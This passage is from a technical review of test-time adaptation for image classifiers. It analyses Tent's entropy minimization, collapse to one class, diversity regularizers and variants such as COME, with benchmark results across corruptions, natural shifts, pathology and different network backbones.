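The mutual information between input and label is the entropy of the label minus its conditional entropy given the input. $H(\bar p)$ estimates the first term and the mean prediction entropy estimates the second, so minimizing $L$ maximizes the estimated mutual information. The second form of the equation shows that $L$ is never positive and is zero exactly when all predictions are identical.

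With four inputs and two classes:

| Predictions | Mean prediction entropy | Marginal entropy | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for A on two inputs, 0.99 for B on two | 0.056 | 0.693 | −0.637 |
| 0.99 for A on three inputs, 0.99 for B on one | 0.056 | 0.568 | −0.512 |
| 0.99 for A on all four | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.5 for each class on all four | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Tent's loss is the same in the first three rows. Collapse gives the lowest possible value of Tent's loss but the highest possible value of the combined loss. Sufficiently small descent steps on the exact combined loss therefore cannot cause collapse in a model whose predictions vary across inputs.

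The gradient shows how this works. With two classes, descent now moves $z_i$ in proportion to

$$p_i(1-p_i)\,(z_i - \bar z), \qquad \bar z = \log\frac{\bar p_A}{1-\bar p_A}$$

Without the marginal term, an input moves toward A if its probability of A exceeds 0.5. Adding the term changes this threshold to the batch's average probability of A. In the ten-input example, this cuts the first push on β from 0.0235 to 0.0005.

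The new term can help prevent collapse but does not reverse it. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ remains, so a fully collapsed model gets almost no gradient from this loss either, and an operator still has to restore the source parameters.

### Published forms of the term

SHOT used this loss in 2020, with $\bar p$ averaged over the whole target set. Liang and colleagues reasoned that a well-adapted model's outputs should be certain for each input and different across inputs. But mutual information stays the same when classes are swapped, so a model that labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat scores as well as a correct one. Liang and colleagues saw that some target features were matched to the wrong class, and added the clustering step described earlier to correct this.

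SHOT's labeling step seems to contribute little on corrupted images. Mummadi and colleagues combined it with Tent and a diversity regularizer on ImageNet-C. Average accuracy over their 15 results was 48.0%, compared with 47.8% without the step.

A live stream poses another problem, because one batch is a poor sample of many classes. Among 64 random images from 1,000 equally common classes, about two pairs will share a class by chance, and a term computed on that batch alone rewards the model for separating them. Mummadi and colleagues therefore use a running average:

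$$p_t = 0.9\,p_{t-1} + 0.1\,p_{\text{batch}}, \qquad L_{\text{div}} = \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the expected class distribution. If $\pi$ is uniform, minimizing $L_{\text{div}}$ is the same as maximizing the marginal entropy of $p_t$. The average is about as stable as one over 19 batches, or some 1,200 images.

They add this to Tent's entropy or to one of two replacements. The hard likelihood ratio is the loss $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the top class, described earlier. The soft version weights every class by its own probability:

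$$L_{\text{slr}} = -\sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

Its gradient is small for uncertain predictions but, unlike the entropy gradient, does not vanish for confident ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 at the highest severity.

| Loss | 15 corruptions, one pass | 15 corruptions, five passes | Contrast, one pass | Contrast, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (Tent) | 46.4 | 39.9 | 27.5 | 1.3 |
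| Entropy and diversity term | 47.6 | 47.8 | 35.6 | 24.1 |
| Hard likelihood ratio and diversity term | 51.2 | 53.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 |
| Soft likelihood ratio and diversity term | 51.9 | 53.1 | 50.3 | 50.7 |

The unadapted model averaged 18.0% accuracy. With the diversity term, extra passes no longer reduced average accuracy, but accuracy on contrast still fell by 11.5 points.

The first two rows differ by more than the diversity term, because Mummadi and colleagues also froze γ and β in the last block of the network whenever they used that term. The likelihood-ratio losses need this freezing, because otherwise the model can lower them without limit by enlarging its logits. The two likelihood-ratio runs also used a different optimizer and a higher learning rate.

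Another, more conclusive ablation removed the diversity term from both likelihood-ratio losses, and with each loss accuracy fell to 0% on some of the corruptions reserved for tuning. The diversity term is therefore even more necessary for a loss that keeps pushing confident predictions than it is for entropy. The two likelihood-ratio methods also lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images, where there is no shift, by between 1.5 and 2.5 points, more than Tent did.

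Marsden, Döbler and Yang later built ROID on the soft likelihood ratio in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023). They weight each input by certainty and diversity, and clip probabilities at 0.99 to limit the growth of the logits.

### When the classes really are unbalanced

A diversity regularizer assumes that the classes are roughly balanced. If three inputs in the four-input table truly belong to A and one to B, the correct confident predictions have a loss of −0.512, but moving one input to the wrong class lowers the loss to −0.637. The incentive to mislabel inputs is larger when a class is rare. If 5% of tissue patches contain tumor, a classifier that labels every patch correctly and with certainty has a loss of −0.199, while one that labels half the patches as tumor, with equal certainty, has a loss of −0.693.

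The gradient limits the harm because its direction depends on whether an input's probability for a class is above or below the batch average. In the batch with three inputs of class A, the average probability of A is 0.745, so an input at 0.99 still moves toward A, while one at 0.70 moves toward B even though the model favors A, probably rightly. The errors therefore fall mainly on uncertain inputs of the common class, at least at first.

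Some evidence suggests that adaptation can tolerate moderate departures from a uniform class distribution. Mummadi and colleagues adapted models to images from only some of the ImageNet classes while keeping the uniform target, and accuracy over all classes remained reasonable even when the subset was small. But they reset the model for each corruption, so the test provides little evidence about a stream that stays skewed for weeks.

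An operator who knows the approximate class frequencies can set $\pi$ to them, which removes most of the objection. Otherwise, the operator can give the term a low weight or average over a longer stretch of the stream, so that a temporary run of one class matters less. The weight is another setting to choose without labels, which is one reason Rusak and colleagues left such terms out of their experiments, although they expect them to help when well tuned. For a two-class stream with a rare class of unknown frequency, plain Tent with frequent resets seems safer than a uniform target.

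### Changing the entropy loss itself

COME and Ranked Entropy Minimization leave the class distribution alone and try to stop predictions from becoming certain too quickly.

COME makes two changes. It first adds an "I do not know" option to the $K$ classes. With $S = \sum_c e^{z_c}$, it computes

$$b_k = \frac{e^{z_k}-1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

These $K+1$ values sum to 1, and COME minimizes their entropy. The model can lower this loss by putting its weight on $u$ instead of on a class. COME also divides the logit vector by its length and multiplies the result by the same length, treating the multiplier as a constant in the backward pass. The gradient can therefore change the direction of the logits but has no component that lengthens them.

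The printed pseudocode omits the parentheses around $e^{z_k}-1$, so code that follows it computes a different quantity. Also, $b_k$ is negative for any logit below zero, which makes its logarithm undefined.

Keeping the norm of the logit vector fixed limits how confident a prediction can be. With 1,000 classes, the top probability cannot exceed about 0.96 at a norm of 10 or 0.13 at a norm of 5. Predictions therefore stay uncertain for inputs on which the source model produced logits with a small norm.

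On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, this raised Tent's accuracy on a vision transformer from 52.8% to 61.2%. Almost two thirds of the gain came from snow, which rose from 10.5% to 58.7%, and frost, which rose from 28.6% to 61.2%. The other 13 corruptions gained about 3.5 points on average. Processing 50,000 images took 130 seconds instead of 129. Zhang and colleagues also tested the two changes separately:

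| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 52.8 | 10.6 |
| Entropy with the extra option | 52.7 | 10.4 |
| Entropy with fixed logit length | 60.9 | 25.5 |
| Both changes | 61.2 | 51.7 |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from fixing the logit length, which takes one line of code. The extra option matters only when combined with this change, and mainly on the worst corruption.

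However, a model can stay under a limit on confidence and still collapse, by giving every input the same moderately confident prediction. Lim and colleagues found that COME did not prevent collapse on CCC, the benchmark with streams of 7.5 million images. Adding COME to ETA on a ResNet-50 lowered accuracy on the Easy level from 43.2% to 6.3%. Adding it to ROID lowered accuracy to 0.12% or 0.13% on each of the three levels, which is close to chance. COME did well when Zhang and colleagues tested it on a different network and shorter streams, so its success may depend on the backbone as well as the stream length.

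Ranked Entropy Minimization uses versions of the same image that differ in difficulty. It hides the 10% and then the 20% of image patches to which the transformer attends most, which are usually parts of the object. Accuracy falls and entropy rises as it hides more. One loss term pulls the prediction for each harder version toward the prediction for an easier one, which it holds constant. A second term applies whenever an easier version $i$ has higher entropy than a harder version $j$:

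$$\max\big(0,\; H(p_i) - H(p_j)\big)$$

Here $H(p_j)$ is constant, so the term lowers the entropy of the easier version only until the two entropies are in the right order. Neither term rewards certainty without limit. Both are still zero for a model that makes the same certain prediction for every input, so they make this degenerate solution harder to reach but don't rule it out.

Han and colleagues ran a vision transformer through 15 severe ImageNet-C corruptions without resets. Error was 55.8% for the source model, 51.0% for Tent and 39.2% for their method, compared with 35.7% for updates using the true labels. Their method took 17 minutes, about twice as long as Tent. Much of its advantage over Tent may come from tuning, since plain Tent reached 40.2% error in a no-reset test by Zhang and colleagues, despite starting from a weaker source model. However, the two streams may differ in length.

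Hiding the background or random patches did not reliably prevent collapse, so the choice of what to hide matters. On the Easy level of CCC, Lim and colleagues measured 66.2% accuracy for Ranked Entropy Minimization, compared with 54.9% for the source transformer. On the Hard level, its accuracy fell to 11.0%, below the source model's 14.8%, and varied widely between runs.

When the corruptions are ordinary and the class frequencies are roughly known, the diversity term is the better first choice because it is the only one of these changes that penalizes collapse. Fixing the logit length adds little computation, so it can be tried alongside the diversity term. Neither has been shown to work well enough on very long streams to justify giving up resets.

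### Signs of an approaching collapse

Falling prediction entropy is a warning of collapse only when marginal entropy and the number of predicted classes fall too. In the ten-input example, marginal entropy dropped from 0.692 to 0.671 by the seventh update, when accuracy was still perfect.

Marginal entropy is easier to interpret when converted to an effective number of classes, $e^{H(\bar p)}$. In the four-input table, this is 2.0 for the even split and 1.06 for the collapsed model. When there are many classes, a single batch gives too low a value, because 64 fully confident predictions can cover at most 64 classes, so it is better to average the probabilities over many batches first. The count of distinct predicted classes is useful even on one batch. With 1,000 equally common classes, 64 random images should contain about 62 different ones, so a count of 20 would be a clear warning sign.

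Lim and colleagues tested how closely such a signal tracks accuracy. On the Hard level of CCC, with ETA as the adaptation method, they report a correlation of 0.88 between accuracy and $C_t$, the concentration measure that triggers their resets. This is almost certainly the magnitude of a negative correlation, because $C_t$ rises as the model favors fewer classes, and a positive correlation would mean that accuracy was highest when predictions were most concentrated.

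Lim and colleagues found that the correlation weakened only to 0.77 when they removed the largest 10% of the logits, so a few extreme values do not explain it. But they measured the correlation on a class-balanced stream where ETA is known to collapse, so it does not show how often the measure would raise a false alarm when class frequencies change. They acknowledge that nobody can distinguish collapse from such a change without labels.

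A fixed set of inputs can help distinguish collapse from a change in the stream's class frequencies. The operator saves a few hundred varied images from the stream early on and periodically runs the adapted model on them without updating it. Because the true classes of these images never change, a continuing fall in the marginal entropy of the model's predictions on them comes from a change in the model. Some change is normal as adaptation corrects errors.

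Collapse to one class is different from the failure that Rusak and colleagues analyze in a theoretical model with two data points, where the logits shrink to zero and every class becomes equally likely. This can happen when a model learns from soft labels that are less certain than its own predictions. For two classes, let the labels come from the same $z$ at a temperature $\tau_t$ and the predictions at a temperature $\tau_s$, where a higher temperature means flatter probabilities. With the labels held constant, descent changes $z$ in proportion to

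$$\sigma(z/\tau_t) - \sigma(z/\tau_s)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $\tau_t$ is larger than $\tau_s$, this moves $z$ toward zero. Tent differentiates through the entropy itself and moves $z$ away from zero, so this failure mainly concerns methods with a separate teacher. Its warning sign is the opposite one: prediction entropy rises toward its maximum, and marginal entropy stays high.

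## Which kinds of shift it corrects

Most of the results so far come from corruptions, where one operation, such as blurring, changes every image in the stream, whereas natural shifts are less uniform. According to the usual explanation, entropy minimization corrects a shift only if the source model's confident predictions are mostly right at the start and the inputs in a batch share the same shift, so that a single γ and β can correct all of them. This explanation predicts many results on natural shifts, but several results contradict it.

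### Digits and rendered objects

Wang and colleagues trained a residual network on SVHN, which contains 73,257 color photographs of house numbers, and adapted it offline to three other digit datasets. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and MNIST-M places the MNIST digits on colored photographic backgrounds. The last column gives the better of two methods that train on labeled source and unlabeled target images together. All numbers are percent errors.

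| Target | Source model | Statistics only | Tent, one pass | Tent, ten passes | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 11.1 |
| USPS | 19.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 14.4 | 18.4 |
| MNIST-M | 39.7 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 36.8 | 22.2 |

In one pass, Tent removed 45% of the errors on MNIST, 16% on USPS and 7% on MNIST-M. The USPS test set has only 2,007 images, enough for 16 updates per pass, so the model may have needed more steps. Nine more passes helped on USPS but hardly helped on MNIST-M, where new normalization statistics also made no difference. This is probably because the backgrounds in MNIST-M vary from image to image, so rescaling a channel by the same amount for every image cannot remove them.

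How accurate the model is before adaptation seems to matter too. Rusak and colleagues minimized entropy on MNIST-M, the same target as in the table, with two models that had already trained on unlabeled MNIST-M images. Both models started with far lower error than in the table, and entropy minimization cut it by more than half, from 4.8% to 2.0% for one and from 11.4% to 5.1% for the other.

Tent fails on the reverse digit shift, from MNIST to SVHN. A model trained on MNIST had an error rate of 71.3% on SVHN, and Tent raised it to 79.8%. Joint training reached 38.7%. The size of the difference between the two data sets cannot explain the failure, because it is the same in both directions. SVHN's house numbers vary in color, font and background, so a model trained to read them can cope with much of MNIST, whereas a model trained on plain handwritten digits learns little about street photographs.

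Entropy minimization does not always harm models that start with low accuracy. Rusak and colleagues also tested four models that had been trained on labeled MNIST and unlabeled SVHN images and were between 31% and 42% accurate on SVHN. Entropy minimization improved all four slightly, but by at most 0.4 percentage points more than recomputing the normalization statistics alone, even with settings chosen using the test labels.

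On VisDA-C, the earlier example with rendered objects and photographs, Tent lowered the source model's error from 56.1% to 45.6%. Evidently, the source model does not have to be right on most inputs for Tent to improve it.

### Changes of style

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, graffiti and embroidery. Rusak and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 had 63.8% error on it without adaptation, 56.1% with entropy minimization and 54.1% with robust pseudo-labeling, a related loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. They had tuned both losses on image corruptions, and the settings also reduced error on this different kind of shift.

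ImageNet-R does not separate its styles, so Rusak and colleagues built ImageNet-D to test styles one at a time. They started from an existing collection with six styles and kept the 164 classes that match ImageNet classes. The table gives error in percent for the ResNet-50 and for EfficientNet-L2, a much larger network also trained on 300 million additional images.

| Style | ResNet-50, source | ResNet-50, statistics only | ResNet-50, entropy | ResNet-50, robust pseudo-labels | EfficientNet-L2, source | EfficientNet-L2, entropy |
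|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 40.1 | 41.1 | 38.4 | 37.3 | 29.2 | 28.7 |
| Painting | 65.1 | 63.5 | 59.2 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 41.7 |
| Clipart | 76.0 | 70.2 | 65.1 | 63.6 | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| Sketch | 82.0 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 56.4 | 48.0 |
| Infograph | 89.6 | 88.2 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 91.3 |
| Quickdraw | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 |

Error on clipart and sketches fell for both networks and both losses, although the ResNet-50 started at 76% and 82%. Quickdraw consists of crude line drawings that neither network can recognize. On these, new normalization statistics alone lowered the ResNet-50's error from 99.2% to 97.8%, but adding entropy updates raised it to 98.5%. Robust pseudo-labeling left the error higher than it was before adaptation.

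The ResNet-50's mistakes help explain why infographics improved and quickdraw did not. It often labels clipart "comic book", sketches "envelope" and infographics "website", recognizing the style instead of the object. About three quarters of its predictions on both infographics and quickdraw are ImageNet classes that do not occur in ImageNet-D. Among the remaining predictions, 59.3% are wrong on infographics and 96.7% on quickdraw. Entropy minimization can therefore build on many correct predictions on infographics but almost none on quickdraw.

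EfficientNet-L2 does not fit this account. It starts with more than twice the ResNet-50's accuracy on infographics, yet entropy minimization raised its error by 13.4 points, and robust pseudo-labeling raised it further, to 94.3%. One possible cause is its batch size of 8, which gives noisier statistics and 16 times as many updates per pass as the ResNet-50's batch size of 128. But the same batch size did no harm on the four easier styles.

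### Shifts without a common cause

Some test sets are harder than the training data without looking different in any consistent way. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are new test sets whose makers repeated the original collection procedures. Models make more errors on both, so the shift is real. Wang and colleagues found that Tent does not reduce these errors, though they give no error rates. The result fits the requirement of a shared shift, because a set of somewhat harder ordinary photographs has no common change that adjusting γ and β could correct.

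ImageNet-A is a more extreme selection of 7,500 unaltered photographs, chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, so the ResNet-50's accuracy is zero by design. Robust pseudo-labeling raised it to 0.13%, about the 0.1% expected from guessing. EfficientNet-L2's error fell from 16.5% to 15.5% with entropy minimization and to 14.8% with robust pseudo-labeling. The photographs have no obvious change in common, so this small gain is hard to attribute to a shared shift.

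WILDS is a collection of tasks with natural shifts. In RxRx1, a model identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, and the shift comes from differences between experiments. In FMoW, it classifies satellite images into 62 types of building or land use, and the shift is across years and regions. In Camelyon17, it detects tumor tissue in image patches from a new hospital. The table gives the test accuracies (in percent) reported by Rusak and colleagues, with settings chosen on labeled validation images.

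| Task | Source model | Statistics only | Entropy | Robust pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 63.1 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 91.0 |
| RxRx1 | 29.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| FMoW | 52.9 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.1 |

Rusak and colleagues suspect that RxRx1 and FMoW do not improve because their test streams mix many experiments or regions, with few images from each. This is plausible, and an operator could test it by sorting the images by experiment or region and adapting to each group separately. They do not report such a test. Mixing does not always prevent a gain, since ImageNet-R mixes many styles and still improved by 7.7 points.

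### From one hospital to another

The Camelyon17 result probably overstates how much Tent helps with natural shifts, although it looks like the strongest evidence that Tent corrects them. The same model was only 81.4% accurate on new patches from its own training hospitals, and recomputing the normalization statistics raised that to 97.8%. Its stored statistics were apparently already poor, and replacing them accounts for 24.9 of the 28.5 points gained at the new hospital.

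Results from 2026 are much less favorable. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods on five architectures, using patches from the five Camelyon17 hospitals and a nine-class task on colorectal tissue. Performance was measured by AUC, which for two classes is the probability that the model scores a random tumor patch above a random normal one. Tent raised the average AUC by 0.001, while statistics-only adaptation lowered it by 0.016. Only two of the architectures have batch statistics to replace, so the drop on those two was about 0.03.

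However, AUC may not reflect a useful correction. If a model labels too many patches normal but still ranks them well, moving the decision threshold improves accuracy and leaves AUC unchanged. The averages also include three transformers in which only the final normalization blocks and the classifier could change. In one of the convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B3, Tent greatly changed the heatmaps that show which pixels influenced a prediction, with a similarity to the originals of 0.48, where 1 means no change. Pathologists who use such heatmaps to check a model would therefore see quite different explanations, even though Tent barely improved average AUC.

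Nielen and colleagues' two-dimensional models were a group-normalized ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, so Tent could update only γ and β. They adapted on 80% of the target images and tested on the rest. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, in percent.

| Task and shift | ResNet, source | ResNet, Tent | Transformer, source | Transformer, Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
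| Breast tissue, between hospitals | 87.4 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| Tumor tissue, between organs | 86.6 | 88.5 | 87.1 | 87.4 |
| Mammograms, between collections | 59.4 | 58.8 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| Brain MRI, between collections | 42.9 | 44.3 | 37.2 | 37.4 |

The mammogram and MRI models start only slightly above chance (50% and 33%, respectively), so the lack of a clear gain is unsurprising. The ResNet's improvement on MRI is about as large as its reported spread.

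For breast tissue, Tent had much larger effects on some pairs of hospitals than the average suggests. Nielen and colleagues tested all 20 ordered pairs, and Tent collapsed to about 50% accuracy on a substantial fraction of them. The ResNet averaged 87.9%, so if it averaged 95 to 97% on the other pairs, it must have collapsed on three or four of the 20. Tent also lowered the ResNet's AUC on this task from 97.0% to 93.9%, although balanced accuracy rose slightly.

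The hospital classifier from the opening example, a ResNet trained at hospital 2, scored about 92% at hospital 4 and 64% at hospital 5 before adaptation. Adaptation moved its share of tumor predictions from 37% to 48% at hospital 4, close to the true 50%, and from 15% to zero at hospital 5. The direction of transfer matters, as it does with SVHN and MNIST. A model trained at hospital 5 scored about 90% at hospital 2 before adaptation.

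At hospital 5, the model initially recognized about 99% of normal patches and 29% of tumor patches, as calculated from its balanced accuracy and the share of patches it labeled as tumor. Its tumor predictions were therefore nearly always right, but its normal predictions, 85% of the total, were right only 58% of the time. Nielen and colleagues argue that this kind of imbalance, present before any update, leads to collapse.

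They tested the idea by weighting each input's entropy by 1/(Kp), where K is the number of classes and p is the estimated share of predictions that go to the input's predicted class. At hospital 5, a normal prediction would initially get a weight of about 0.6 and a tumor prediction about 3.3. With this weighting, the ResNet averaged 96.5% over the hospital pairs and never collapsed. Because the shifts and source models were the same as for Tent, this is good evidence that the imbalance causes the collapse. But like a diversity regularizer, the weighting suits these balanced data better than data in which tumors are rare.

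For mild changes in scanners or staining, correcting the image may be safer than adapting the model. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) compared twenty methods for outlining structures in seven kinds of medical image, and found that methods that transform the input were more stable under mild appearance changes.

### Financial series and video with sound

There is less evidence outside image classification. In *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network on data from 2000 to 2016 to predict whether a price would rise or fall the next day, then tested it on data from 2020 to 2025. Their method updates γ and β to reduce entropy, but it adapts more conservatively than Tent because added terms favor consistency between altered copies of the data and small changes from day to day.

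| Series | No adaptation (%) | Statistics only (%) | γ and β updated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPY, a fund tracking the S&P 500 | 50.4 | 49.8 | 51.2 |
| QQQ, a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 | 50.3 | 52.5 | 46.3 |
| Euro–dollar exchange rate | 51.6 | 52.0 | 51.6 |

The source model is close to guessing, so its confidence carries little information and there is little reason to expect entropy minimization to help. Each accuracy is based on about 1,500 trading days and has a standard error of 1.3 points, so most of the differences are too small to interpret. The four-point drop in accuracy on QQQ is harder to dismiss, and tests of the forecast losses also favored no adaptation there.

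Wu and colleagues had better results on electrical transformer data to which they added artificial drift. When the mean and variance changed gradually, updating γ and β reduced the later forecast errors. Errors remained large after abrupt changes in the periodic pattern, even with new statistics. Numerical forecasts have no class probabilities from which to compute entropy, so they instead minimized the disagreement between forecasts for altered copies of the input. The result therefore supports updating γ and β more than using entropy as a loss.

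Video with sound is a harder case for the two-part explanation, even though the shift was artificial. In *Representation Editing for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation*, Huang, Wu and Yang (2026) corrupted the video and left the sound intact. Tent slightly lowered the average accuracy over 15 corruptions, from 60.5% to 60.1% on one data set and from 56.2% to 56.1% on another. On the first data set, fog reduced accuracy to 44.7%, and Tent reduced it further to 33.7%, although every clip had the same corruption and the model started far above chance.

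### What the two conditions miss

A shared shift and a reasonable start are therefore not enough. Whether entropy minimization can correct a shift also depends on the model. *No Frames, Just Frequencies* (Corti, Becker and Saukh, 2026) tested 63 mixtures of corruptions, each applying a fixed sequence of changes to the images. Entropy minimization clearly helped only one of three small networks, ConvNeXtV2-Femto, and destabilized the other two.

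The balance of the initial predictions explains some of these exceptions. In ImageNet-C images with severe fog, Nielen and colleagues found that the group-normalized ResNet-50 labeled 25.5% as "geyser" before entropy minimization and 99.3% after, although only 0.2% show one. With moderate Gaussian noise, the model remained stable, and the class it predicted most often after adaptation had only 0.3% of the predictions, compared with 0.2% before. Something similar may have happened with the foggy videos and with EfficientNet-L2 on infographics, but neither paper reports how the initial predictions were distributed. Imbalance does not always make adaptation fail, since the ResNet-50 that often mistook sketches for envelopes still improved on sketches.

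An operator who roughly knows the true class frequencies can check for the risk of collapse before making any update by running the source model on several hundred inputs, with new statistics if it uses batch normalization, and comparing the predicted class shares with the expected ones. In the hospital experiments, which had two equally common classes, a 63–37 split was harmless and an 85–15 split led to collapse. The results do not show where between these splits collapse becomes a risk. The check also cannot detect errors that cancel out, as when a model mistakes equal numbers of normal and tumor patches for each other. A balanced result therefore suggests that collapse is less likely, but not that adaptation will improve accuracy.

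## Strong pretrained and robust backbones

Most of the large reported gains come from ordinary residual networks, which make many errors on shifted images and so leave a lot to correct. Many operators now start from a model pretrained on a very large dataset or trained to withstand distortions, and it is less clear that adapting such a model is worthwhile. Rusak and colleagues found consistent improvements regardless of architecture, size or pretraining. Later tests on transformers and image-text models include gains close to zero and some clear losses. These findings can both be right, because the model's normalization layers and the length of the test stream predict the gain better than the strength of the source model does.

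### ImageNet-C results by backbone

The 2021 results of Rusak and colleagues are the best evidence that strong models still gain from entropy minimization. The table gives mCE on ImageNet-C before and after adaptation. "Robust augmentation" means training with DeepAugment and AugMix, which heavily alter the training images.

| Source model | Parameters (millions) | Unadapted | Adapted | Points gained | Relative reduction |
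|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.7 | 51.6 | 25.1 | 33% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 88 | 66.6 | 44.3 | 22.3 | 33% |
| DenseNet-161 | 28 | 66.4 | 47.7 | 18.7 | 28% |
| ResNet-50, robust augmentation | 26 | 53.6 | 42.6 | 11.0 | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101, 3.5 billion images | 88 | 51.7 | 40.8 | 10.9 | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101, robust augmentation | 88 | 44.5 | 35.5 | 9.0 | 20% |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 480 | 28.3 | 23.0 | 5.3 | 19% |

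The gain in points shows how much a user will notice. Using the rough conversion from mCE to plain error, adaptation prevents about 20 errors per 100 corrupted images for the ordinary ResNet-50 and about 4, a fifth as many, for EfficientNet-L2. The relative reduction, which accounts for a better model having fewer errors to remove, falls much less, from 33% to 19%.

Neither measure accounts for a model's errors on clean images, which adaptation to a corruption is unlikely to fix. Clean error is 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 11.6% for EfficientNet-L2. With the same rough conversion, entropy minimization closes about 54% of the gap between corrupted and clean error for the ordinary ResNet-50, 46% for the robust one and 40% for EfficientNet-L2. The method therefore becomes less effective on stronger models, but not dramatically.

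Rusak and colleagues ran these experiments offline and with the label-based tuning described earlier, both of which favor adaptation. EfficientNet-L2 is a partial exception. Its size limited them to one pass, so its gain may be understated.

The normalization statistics also account for much of the decline in total gain, which halves from the ordinary ResNeXt-101 to the version pretrained on 3.5 billion images. New statistics do not improve the pretrained version. Once they are in place, updating γ and β by entropy minimization lowers its mCE by 11.0 points, compared with 12.5 for the ordinary model.

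The gains from robust augmentation and adaptation partly overlap. For ResNet-50, augmentation alone lowers mCE by 23.1 points and adaptation alone by 25.1, but together they lower it by 34.1 rather than the full 48.2. They are still worth combining, since the adapted robust ResNet-50 has a lower mCE (42.6) than the unadapted robust ResNeXt-101 (44.5), which has more than three times as many parameters.

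On changes of style, strong models sometimes gain more than weak ones. On the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, entropy minimization lowered EfficientNet-L2's error from 23.5% to 19.7%, a relative reduction of 16%, compared with 12% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On the sketches in ImageNet-D, robust pseudo-labeling lowered the robust ResNet-50's error by 13.9 points and the ordinary one's by 9.0. Perhaps the robust network recognizes enough sketches at the start to guide the updates better. Evidently, a model trained to withstand one kind of shift can still benefit from adapting to another.

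On stronger backbones, the smaller accuracy gain from entropy minimization has to outweigh the same kinds of harm. Rusak and colleagues measured two of these harms on the ordinary ResNet-50. With entropy minimization, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 2.3 to 10.6 percentage points. The calibration figures for robust pseudo-labeling are identical at every severity, so one row may be a copying error. After the model adapted to images at the highest corruption severity, its accuracy on clean images fell from 74.2% to 68.0%, even with normalization statistics recomputed for the clean images. Rusak and colleagues do not report either measurement for the stronger backbones. If the input stream often returns to clean images, a strong model could lose more accuracy on them than it gains on the corrupted ones.

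### Batch, group and layer normalization

Whether Tent works can depend on the type of normalization layer. In the CIFAR-10-C comparison by Rusak and colleagues described earlier, the group-normalized network was 7.2 points ahead of the batch-normalized one before entropy minimization and 4.9 points behind afterward.

The group-normalized ResNet-50 whose mCE rose from 55.0 to 56.4 belongs to BigTransfer, a family of models pretrained for reuse on other tasks. The robustly augmented ResNet-50 is the same size and started with nearly the same mCE, but improved by 11 points. This suggests that initial strength does not determine the gain. However, the robustly augmented model uses batch normalization, so its gain also includes the effect of re-estimating the normalization statistics on test data, and nobody has released a batch-normalized BigTransfer model for an exact comparison.

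Kim and colleagues tested all three types of normalization on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The last column gives the error when they minimized the same loss with adjustable activation functions. All figures are percentages.

| Source model | Unadapted error | Statistics only | Tent | Adjustable activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 82.03 | 68.10 | 66.50 | 64.95 |
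| ResNet-50, group normalization | 69.52 | no change | 69.60 | 66.84 |
| ViT-B/16, layer normalization | 62.10 | no change | 53.85 | 51.79 |

The transformer has the lowest initial error, and the entropy updates improve it by 8.25 points, compared with 1.60 for the batch-normalized ResNet-50 after its statistics are replaced. The group-normalized network gains nothing from the updates. Its lack of stored statistics cannot explain this, because the transformer also lacks them and still improves.

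One possible explanation for the unchanged average is that gains on some corruptions are offset by collapse on others, such as the severe fog in the tests by Nielen and colleagues.

Adaptation can also repair the features of the group-normalized network. CMF, a more elaborate successor of Tent, reached 64.30% error on this network, and adding adjustable activations lowered this to 55.46%. The higher learning rate for the activation parameters, noted earlier, may account for part of that improvement.

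### What changes in a transformer

In a vision transformer, layer normalization rescales each token (the vector that represents one image patch) separately and applies the same γ and β to every token. Since there are no batch statistics to replace, the predictions for the first batch are exactly the same as the source model's.

The scale also acts in a different place. In a ViT, a normalization layer comes directly before each attention layer, which compares pairs of tokens to decide how strongly each should influence the other. Leaving out the shift, the comparison between normalized tokens $\hat{x}_i$ and $\hat{x}_j$ is proportional to

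$$\big(W_Q(\gamma \odot \hat{x}_i)\big)^{\top}\big(W_K(\gamma \odot \hat{x}_j)\big)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are frozen weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. Since γ appears twice, raising every scale by 10% raises the score by 21%. Updating γ can thus change which parts of an image the model combines, as well as how strongly it responds to each channel.

Tent can fail with small batches even when a model's normalization does not depend on the batch. Kim and colleagues found that Tent with batches of 4 raised the transformer's error from 62.10% to 89.92%. Noisy batch statistics cannot be the cause. The number of updates is a more likely one, since 50,000 images make 12,500 batches of 4 but only 391 of up to 128. But Tent did not fail with one image per update in the experiment by Han and colleagues, so the learning rate probably matters too. Kim and colleagues refer to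 a learning-rate search on a wide residual network, and the rate that worked best there may not have suited the transformer.

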